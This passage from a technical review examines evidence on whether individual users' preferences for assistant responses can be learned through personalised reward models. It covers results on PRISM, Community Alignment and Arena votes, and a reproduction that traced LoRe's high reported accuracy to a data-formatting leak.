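Raising the rank lets the model represent a rare taste, but every user must then give proportionally more comparisons, even users whose weight on each new dimension is zero. Lee and colleagues' model predicts tastes from recorded facts about users, so it doesn't need these extra comparisons from each user, but it helps a minority only if those facts identify its members.

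A personal term outside the shared basis can represent a taste that nobody else has, but it can add many unknowns to estimate. By the earlier formula 2√(r/m), a typical error of 1 takes 20 comparisons with five shared dimensions, but over 16,000 with a free weight on each of 4,096 features. Restricting the term to 16 readable features, such as length and formality, reduces the number of comparisons to 64.

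Eldagla and colleagues' individual deviations need fewer comparisons because they stay inside the shared basis, so they cannot capture preferences outside it. They can also fit noise. Fitting deviations to five comparisons per user lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points for 60 new users in Community Alignment, a dataset of votes from five countries.

A model that groups users into types needs far fewer comparisons from each person if the types are already known. In the example with a 2% minority, the odds that a new user belongs to it start at 1 to 49. Each choice of a short response over a long one multiplies these odds by 7.4, and each opposite choice divides them by 7.4. The minority type therefore becomes the more likely one once a user has made two more short choices than long ones. A minority user reaches that point after about five random comparisons, instead of 32. Learning the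 types takes the most data. If 1,000 users give 76 comparisons each, a type with 2% of the users supplies only 1,520 comparisons.

In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) let the mixture weights depend on the prompt, so different user types can dominate for different tasks. They prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has irreducible error when users form subgroups. But if each prompt has only two responses, a flexible single model can match the mixture's average choice probability exactly. The mixture predicts better only when there is information about the user's type, which their method learns from a small extra set of votes labelled with context. A related mixture, in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026), adapts to a target preference with about 50 examples.

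If the developer knows during training which users are in the minority, they can give those users' votes more weight without collecting new data. For DSP, Zhao and colleagues found that this weighting raised P-RLHF's accuracy for the minority from 69.7% to 72.7% but lowered it for the majority from 78.4% to 76.4%. Training further on minority votes alone gave 82.7% for the minority and 49.4% for the majority. Their method, PAFO, trains a specialist model for each group and then trains one model to imitate the right specialist for each user. It reached 74.5% for the minority and 78.7% for the majority, and it does not need group labels after training.

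Users can also state their tastes in words, which requires no comparisons. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), reward models chose the right response 70% to 75% of the time without a user profile, while a model given the user's true criteria was right at least 97.8% of the time. The second result is an upper limit, because the same criteria defined the right answers. *PersonaFeedback* (2025) reports that a written profile worked better than retrieved fragments of past conversations, which were usually no more useful than no information about the user.

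But people do not always describe their own tastes well. In *DRACULA*, GPT-5 predicted users' choices with a score of 0.60 from five rules each user wrote, 0.63 from five rules a model inferred from the user's past choices, and 0.68 from the past choices themselves. A written profile is therefore most useful before a user has made many choices, or for a rare taste that the shared basis leaves out.

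## What people's judgements of assistant responses show

The bounds give how many comparisons users must supply if their preferences share a low-rank structure. Whether real users' preferences do is an empirical question, and Kang describes the evidence for personalised alignment as mixed. The clearest conflict is between two studies from late 2026. Eldagla and colleagues looked for individual preferences in two large datasets and found none that improved predictions, while Fradkin and colleagues estimated from Arena votes that tastes vary widely.

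### What a fair test needs

A personalised model can beat an off-the-shelf reward model by learning only what everyone in the dataset likes, so the right baseline is the population direction alone, fitted to the same votes.

The test votes should also be on prompts that don't appear in the training set. If a user has compared several responses to one prompt, splitting the data by pair puts the same texts in both the training set and the test set, and a model can memorise which response tends to win. Eldagla and colleagues therefore held out whole conversation turns, and in their simulated data they held out whole prompts.

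A more direct check is to predict a user's test votes twice, once with the direction fitted to that user and once with a direction fitted to somebody else. In the earlier example, Ana picks the long, warm response A over the short, warm response C 88% of the time. Her own direction predicts these votes correctly 88% of the time, and so does Carla's. Ben's and Dev's are correct only 12% of the time, so the average for the other three users is 37%. If everybody had the same tastes, a user's own direction and other users' directions would be equally accurate, whether that accuracy was high or low.

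If users differ along several lasting dimensions, accuracy on new votes should also rise with the model's rank (its number of basis functions) and then level off. If accuracy stays flat, the extra dimensions add nothing, and if it falls, the model is memorising its training votes. This check isn't enough on its own, because one dimension with positive and negative weights can describe two groups with opposite tastes.

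A method that finds no preference may just be too weak to detect one. Adding an artificial preference of known strength to the same data shows whether the method would have detected a real one of that strength.

### Why simulated users cannot settle the matter

Researchers can generate as many votes as they want from simulated users, but they have to decide how those users differ. For PersonalLLM, Li, Namkoong and colleagues built a large population of simulated users from existing reward models. In the version that Bose and colleagues used to test LoRe, each user's score for a response is a weighted average of ten reward models' scores. The population's preference matrix therefore has rank ten or less, however many users it has. If a low-rank model does well on this data, that shows it can recover a low-rank structure, but not that real people's preferences have one.

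The simulated votes are also unusually clean, because each one compares the response that the user's reward function scores highest out of eight with the one it scores lowest. Users defined by a short list of traits have the same built-in structure.

Asking a language model to play a real person avoids choosing the structure by hand, but the simulation can match average preferences while capturing little of how individuals differ. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using the person's demographic details and their own description of their values and of how an AI should behave. GPT-4o saw the participant's four conversations with different models and picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, against 25% by chance. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, its accuracy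 fell to 32%. Yet its votes had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the models' overall popularity.

This weakens one of the more favourable results for personalisation. Shenfeld and colleagues found that after fewer than ten answers from each new user, PReF predicted preferences on PRISM with an AUC (a measure of ranking accuracy) 10–15% better than a pooled model's. But they had used language models to fill in missing votes, so the gain may partly reflect how those models simulate differences between people.

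### Reward Basis Decomposition on real votes

Eldagla and colleagues applied their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, to PRISM and Community Alignment. This method is the model introduced earlier, in which each user's weights on a shared basis are a population term plus an individual deviation.

The PRISM participants wrote their own prompts in late 2023. Some conversations could be on any topic, while others were about the participant's values or a controversial subject. In the opening turn, participants saw responses from up to four language models and rated each on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They then continued with the model they rated highest and saw two responses from it at each later turn. The dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 ratings of responses from 21 models. For their test, Eldagla and colleagues kept 1,029 users and held out 15,754 pairs of responses, a median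 of 15 per user.

Community Alignment covers 15,000 people and has more votes per person. Eldagla and colleagues sampled 200 English-language users who each had at least 50 usable pairs, and the median user in the sample had 225. They put a fifth of the turns into a validation set and another fifth into a test set, which leaves about 135 training pairs for a typical user.

In both cases the features were the 4,096 numbers that a frozen reward model, Skywork, computes for each response. On Community Alignment, the pretrained Skywork model predicted 64.0% of test votes. The new model predicted about 67%, regardless of its rank.

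All of that gain came from the population direction. Removing the personal terms changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. On both datasets, a user's own direction predicted their votes no better than a randomly chosen other user's direction did.

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether too strong a penalty on individual deviations could explain the lack of a gain. In their original search, the largest penalty had performed best on the validation set, which suggests that the deviations were fitting noise. They then tried nine strengths, including no penalty, and the personal terms made no clear difference at any of them. Without a penalty, the terms contributed −0.0012 ± 0.0024. They also found no gain when they restricted the test to the 141 users with at least 200 pairs, or to the 37 with at least 250.

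They also tested adaptation to new users. They fitted the shared basis and the population direction to 140 users, froze both, and then used a limited number of votes to estimate only the deviations of the other 60 users.

| Votes from each new user | Population direction alone | With individual deviation | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
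| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adaptation never helped, but the population direction worked as well for these new users as for the users whose votes produced it, and it beat the pretrained model by 2.9 points.

The name "population direction" can mislead, because the direction describes one dataset, not people in general. It depends on who voted, what they asked and which responses they saw. The direction fitted to PRISM predicted 59.8% of Community Alignment votes, compared with 63.6% for the pretrained model and 70.5% for a direction fitted to Community Alignment and tested on the same split.

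### How strong a signal the test could detect

Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the method could find individual preferences in PRISM by adding artificial ones. They removed the existing preference along one direction of the embeddings, divided the users into two groups with opposite preferences along it, and added an artificial difference between chosen and rejected responses. Each user had 15 pairs. The table shows accuracy for a randomly chosen direction. A strength of 1 means the added difference equals the typical distance between two responses' embeddings.

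| Strength of planted preference | User's own direction | One direction for everybody |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 57% |
| 4 | 90% | 53% |

Planting a preference along a direction for confidence or fluency gave almost the same results. So 15 pairs per user are enough to find a strong preference that divides users into two groups.

But even the weaker of the two planted preferences is very strong. If the difference between two responses were spread evenly over all 4,096 directions, its component in each direction would be 1/64 of its length, or about 0.016. The planted difference is 0.5, roughly 30 times as large. Real embeddings are not so evenly spread, but the test doesn't show what would happen at a strength of, say, 0.05. The planted preferences also have the simplest possible structure, since one signed dimension describes every user.

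A second control used 60 simulated users with tastes along ten concepts, such as formatting and confidence. They gave 14,400 votes on 1,200 responses and disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs. A single shared direction predicted 52% of test votes, while each user's own direction predicted 91%. Averaged over four versions of the population, a user's own direction predicted their votes 40 percentage points better than another user's direction did, compared with a difference of about zero in the real data.

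These simulated users were also easier to learn about than people, because Eldagla and colleagues dropped pairs where a user had almost no preference, and the users never contradicted themselves. Even so, the method matched only about half of them to the correct planted direction.

Eldagla and colleagues limit the null result to what their method can recover with these features, this class of model and these data, so it does not establish that people have the same preferences. They also used only one reward model to compute the features. Their ± figures cover only variation between training runs, not the chance that another 200 people would have produced a different result.

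### The correction to LoRe

The null result contradicts some of the best earlier evidence for low-rank preferences among real users. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71.0% of votes on PRISM, compared with 62.5% for a pooled model. LoRe was as accurate for new users as for those in the training data, although users had supplied fewer than four examples each on average. A gain this large was surprising, because four votes are few even for learning one weight.

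Eldagla and colleagues ran the released code and got a held-out accuracy of about 98%, which is implausibly high for votes on which people contradict themselves. They traced the problem to the data preparation code, which stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected text reached the reward model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. The model could identify the rejected response from this punctuation without learning anything about preferences, and the test set contained the same clue.

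With both responses in the same format, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. Eldagla and colleagues also discarded 151 of the 12,999 turns because they had no rejected response. They fixed a second error, in which code meant to keep LoRe's basis close to the pretrained model's scoring direction loaded a column from an unrelated internal layer instead.

It is less clear how the formatting error affected the published 71.0%. Eldagla and colleagues cite private correspondence in which the LoRe team attributed the discrepancy to the preprocessing. But a pooled model can use the brackets as easily as a personalised one, so the error does not by itself explain why LoRe led by 8.5 points. Without a corrected run of the original comparison, that lead cannot be used as evidence either way.

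On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe predicted 99.5% of training votes but only 61% of test votes, about three points below the pretrained model. It nearly matched the pretrained model at rank one and got worse as the rank rose, as expected if it were memorising the training votes.

The LoRe paper of April 2025 gives the original figures and does not appear to have been corrected. Its other results may be unaffected, because the code from Bose and colleagues has separate scripts for preparing PRISM, PersonalLLM and a dataset of Reddit summaries. The Reddit result is the only other one based on real people, 40 crowd workers with about 4,000 votes each. With 100 training votes from each of 20 workers, LoRe predicted 65.6% of test votes correctly and the pooled model 60.0%. With 150 votes each, the figures were 66.5% and 63.7%, so LoRe's lead fell from 5.6 points to 2.8 when the pooled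 model had more data. Even if the remaining lead is real, it concerns professional annotators judging summaries.

Other researchers have since used LoRe as a baseline, and each comparison depends on how they prepared their data. For instance, *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) tests it on reviews from Amazon, Yelp and Google. The best personalised reward model there did no better than a ranker that had a written profile of the user and no votes.

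### Wide differences in taste on Arena

Fradkin and colleagues took an economics approach, analysing 128,317 English-language Arena votes from the summer of 2024 and the spring and summer of 2025, covering 105 language models. Their MNL model predicts each vote from 13 features of the responses, such as length and whether they contain a table, together with the model that wrote each response and a language model's score for factual accuracy. It estimates the average weight on each feature and how much the weights vary, rather than fitting weights for each voter.

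| Feature | Average weight | Standard deviation | Share with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | −0.06 | 1.5 | 48% |
| Emoji | 0.10 | 0.99 | 46% |
| Table | 0.16 | 0.78 | 42% |
| Length | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9% |

The weight on length is per standard deviation of length, and the other weights are for the presence of a feature. Users are almost evenly divided over links and emoji, so a model of average taste would give these features weights near zero, even though many users care about them a great deal.

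A service that knew about such differences could use them to choose better responses for each user. For each of 4,916 prompts, Fradkin and colleagues collected responses from ten models and calculated which one each of 1,000 simulated users would like best. Serving the response that best suited the average user was predicted to beat always serving Gemini 2.5 Pro in 54% of cases. Tailoring the choice to each user's tastes raised this to 65% and accounted for 69% of the total gain in utility.

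The gain does not depend on having ten different models. Knowing the user's tastes still gave a win rate of 61% when the service chose among ten responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. Telling Gemini in words what the user liked gave 68%, but this would fall to 61% if links were worth nothing to anyone. No person judged these choices. The model that estimated the tastes also predicted the win rates, so any error in the estimated tastes would carry over into them.

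### Lasting and momentary tastes

The Arena estimates treat every vote as coming from a new person, so they detect differences between people from how predictable the votes are. Suppose one response would be better than another by 2 units of utility if links did not matter, and would therefore win 88% of the time. It also contains a link, which half of users value at 1.5 and the other half at −1.5. The first half pick it 97% of the time and the second half 62%, for an average of 80%. When votes are less predictable on pairs that differ in links, the model attributes this to disagreement about links.

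Factors other than differences in taste could also make those votes less predictable. A link is useful when someone wants a source but clutter when they want a joke, so people with identical tastes could produce the same 80%. The model lets its weights depend on three summary scores for the prompt, but it treats any effect of the prompt that those scores miss as variation in taste. The model also gives a broken link the same value as a working one.

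Only repeated votes from the same people could separate lasting tastes from momentary ones. Arena links some votes to the same voter, mostly within a single sitting, but the estimates do not use these links. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge that their personalisation results depend on tastes persisting. If the variation were entirely momentary, a user's history would not help predict what they would prefer on the next request, and the predicted win rate would drop from 65% back to about 54%.

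### Rankings from 115 Arena users

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked 20 language models separately for each of the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times in an earlier Arena dataset of 13,383 users. They used two methods, the Bradley–Terry model and Elo ratings, which start every model at the same score and adjust it after each vote. They then compared each user's ranking with the ranking from all users.

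The average correlation was 0.43 with Elo ratings and 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model, under which 57% of users had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that aggregate rankings do not reflect most users' preferences.

Noise would also produce low correlations. These users submitted 59 queries on average, so with 20 models, each model appeared in about six of a user's votes. Suppose all users had identical tastes and the models' true strengths had a standard deviation of 0.6, or about 100 Elo points. With six votes per model, the standard error would be about 0.9, and a user's ranking would correlate with the true one at about 0.5. The Elo result is close to that, so it gives little reason to think that tastes differ.

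The Bradley–Terry figure is lower than noise of this kind would explain, but it is also hard to attribute to users' tastes, because both methods estimate the same quantity from the same votes. With so few votes, some models win or lose every comparison. The likelihood then has no maximum, as with Dev's single vote, and the order of those models depends on where the software stops. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that the Bradley–Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences. Splitting each user's votes in half and checking whether the two halves give similar rankings would be a simple way to decide between these explanations. Their significance tests do not address this, because they test whether the correlation with the overall ranking differs from zero.

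They also predicted users' rankings of the models from the topics and writing style of their queries. This reduced the error by 35% for Elo ratings and 12% for Bradley–Terry, compared with predicting the average user's ranking. These gains are probably overestimated, because the networks that made the predictions had 778 inputs but were trained on only 97 users, and the 18 test users had also been used to select the networks' design. Part of any real gain may come from differences in what people ask, since someone who mostly asks about code could rank the models differently from a historian with the same tastes.

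### Returning to the same people

Of these studies, only PRISM-X had people judge models fitted to their own earlier votes. In September 2025, the 530 returning participants, from 52 countries, each held four rounds of conversation with four unlabelled models. The first was the standard 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The second was the same model fine-tuned on everybody's PRISM ratings. The third also learned a personal vector for each participant, built as a weighted combination of shared components, which makes it low-rank. The fourth had a description of the participant in its prompt.

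| Model | Chosen after the first response | Average rating compared with the standard model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, personal | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned, pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Standard | 22.0% | – |
| Description in prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Fine-tuning on people's ratings helped, and most of the benefit came from the pooled ratings. The difference between the personal and pooled models in first choices corresponds to a win rate of about 53% in a direct contest, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054 after correction for multiple tests). The models differed significantly in ratings, by 1.5 points, but not in final rankings. Their first responses were about equally long, so length does not explain the gap between them.

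It is also uncertain whether the participants' own tastes explain the result, because the personal model had a different training objective and extra parameters, which might improve its responses for everybody. The study could have tested this by having some participants talk to a model that used another person's vector. The comparison with another user's direction does the same for predictions.

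Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, compared more methods on the original PRISM data. They trained the shared part of each method on 1,232 users with an average of 22 votes, then adapted it to 139 new users with about 15 votes each. For contrast, they used a version of the Reddit summaries in which each user has one of two opposite tastes in style. It had ten training users with about 2,100 votes each and 31 new users with 100 each. The table shows each method's accuracy for new users. PAL represents each user as an ideal point and scores responses higher the closer they are to it.

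| Model | Reddit, two opposite tastes | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 73.7% | 77.9% |
| PAL | 87.0% | 70.7% |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 66.0% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 68.4% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 74.3% |

Personalisation can therefore help a lot when tastes are sharply opposed and votes are plentiful, but on PRISM no personalised method beat the pooled model. Its lead over PReF is uncertain, since its accuracy varied by 3.6 points between runs and PReF's by 2.2. The way the model scored a response mattered more than whether it was personalised. A second pooled model, which averaged its score over all the words of a response instead of taking it from the last word, reached only 62.1%.

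The PRISM figures also can't be compared across studies. Pooled accuracy was 60.2% in the tests of VRF, 62.5% in the LoRe paper, 63.3% for the population direction of Eldagla and colleagues, and 77.9% here. This spread, which comes from differences in how the pairs were prepared and the models trained, is far larger than the 1.4 points VRF gained by personalising.

A more accurate reward model may not improve an assistant's responses. Rezk and colleagues used the reward models to steer a language model word by word, and found only a weak relationship between a reward model's accuracy and how well the steered model ranked the same responses. When the task was to write paper titles in an author's style, reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 points led to almost identical output. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, putting relevant examples of the user's past choices in the prompt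 worked better than steering with any of the reward models.

### Too few comparisons

Four explanations could reconcile the wide spread among users on Arena with the lack of individual signal elsewhere. The simplest is that users gave too few votes, which is plausible for PRISM. With a prior based on the Arena estimates, 15 votes would remove at most 40% of the uncertainty about a user's taste for length, and less of the uncertainty about tastes for rare features.

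This explanation is weaker for Community Alignment, where 135 training votes would remove up to 86% of that uncertainty, and the users with the most votes showed no gain either.

The Arena estimates also suggest roughly how large the gain should have been. If tastes for the 13 features vary as much as Fradkin and colleagues estimate and are all lasting, knowing them perfectly would raise the accuracy of predicted votes by about four to six percentage points. This assumes utilities are normally distributed and allows for two responses to the same prompt being more alike than two unrelated ones. If only half of the variance is lasting, an ideal method with 135 votes per user should still gain one or two points. Eldagla and colleagues found no gain, with a spread of 0.2 points between runs. If a fifth of the variance is lasting, the expected gain is about half a point or less, which would be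 easy to miss.

Their method is not ideal, because it has to find which of 4,096 features matter, whereas the calculation assumes the 13 are known. Still, a shortage of votes does not seem enough to hide differences as large and lasting as the Arena estimates suggest.

### Unsuitable features

The frozen Skywork embeddings come from a model trained to find what people agree on. Barreto and colleagues found with simulated raters that such training can remove information about the qualities on which people disagree. The planted signals can't rule this out, because Eldagla and colleagues added them directly to the embeddings. The signals show that the method can detect a taste that the embeddings encode, but not that the embeddings encode real people's tastes.

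The embeddings clearly retained some relevant qualities. Eldagla and colleagues found a stable direction for formatting in them, with nearly the same estimate from each of two separate halves of their examples. A lasting disagreement over formatting, one of the larger divisions on Arena, should therefore have been detectable in principle, though subtler tastes, such as a dislike of being lectured, might not have been.

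Rezk and colleagues fine-tuned the reward model together with the personal parameters instead of using frozen features, and the pooled model still did best on PRISM. But their backbone had only half a billion parameters and may have been too small to capture subtle qualities.

### Unstable tastes

If people's tastes change from one request to the next, Arena votes would show a wide spread and a personal direction would predict nothing. Both results could therefore be correct.

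In PRISM-X, 92% of participants agreed that the descriptions of ideal AI behaviour they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences. This is some evidence that preferences are stable, but people tend to endorse their own words, and 47% edited the text when given the chance. A general statement can also stay true while the choices it is supposed to explain vary. For example, someone may always want "clear" answers but find a table clear one day and fussy the next.

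More specifically, each person's preferences may be consistent within a kind of task but not across tasks. A single list of weights per user would average out these differences. None of these tests fitted separate weights for each user and type of prompt.

### Responses and prompts on which people agree

Comparisons can reveal personal tastes only if the responses differ in ways that people disagree about. In PRISM, the language models were instructed to keep their responses under 50 words to limit the influence of length, which left little room for tables, headings or long explanations. After the first turn, both responses also came from the same model. Arena responses average 800 tokens and come from different models with different styles, so a taste for length or tables has far more opportunity to affect the vote.

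Community Alignment may be closer to PRISM in this respect. Always picking the response with more words correctly predicted only 50.8% of its 66,540 test votes, while on Arena a response one standard deviation longer wins 60% of the time. An average near 50% could mean that some users prefer longer responses and others shorter ones, or that the responses hardly differed in length.

The topics are a less likely cause. PRISM asked people to discuss their values and controversial subjects, where disagreement should be greatest. In PRISM-X, the fine-tuned models' advantage was about the same on these subjects as in open conversation.

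Unstable tastes and responses that are too alike therefore fit the results best. More votes will not help if tastes are unstable, but if the responses are too alike, the same users might reveal lasting tastes when comparing a table with a paragraph. PRISM-X already contains much of the data needed for a test. Researchers could fit each person's direction to their 2023 ratings, then check whether it predicts that person's 2025 choices better than another participant's direction does. Even a small advantage would be evidence of a taste that had lasted two years, but finding none would not settle the matter, because the first responses in 2025 were still short, averaging between 262 and 355 characters depending on the model.
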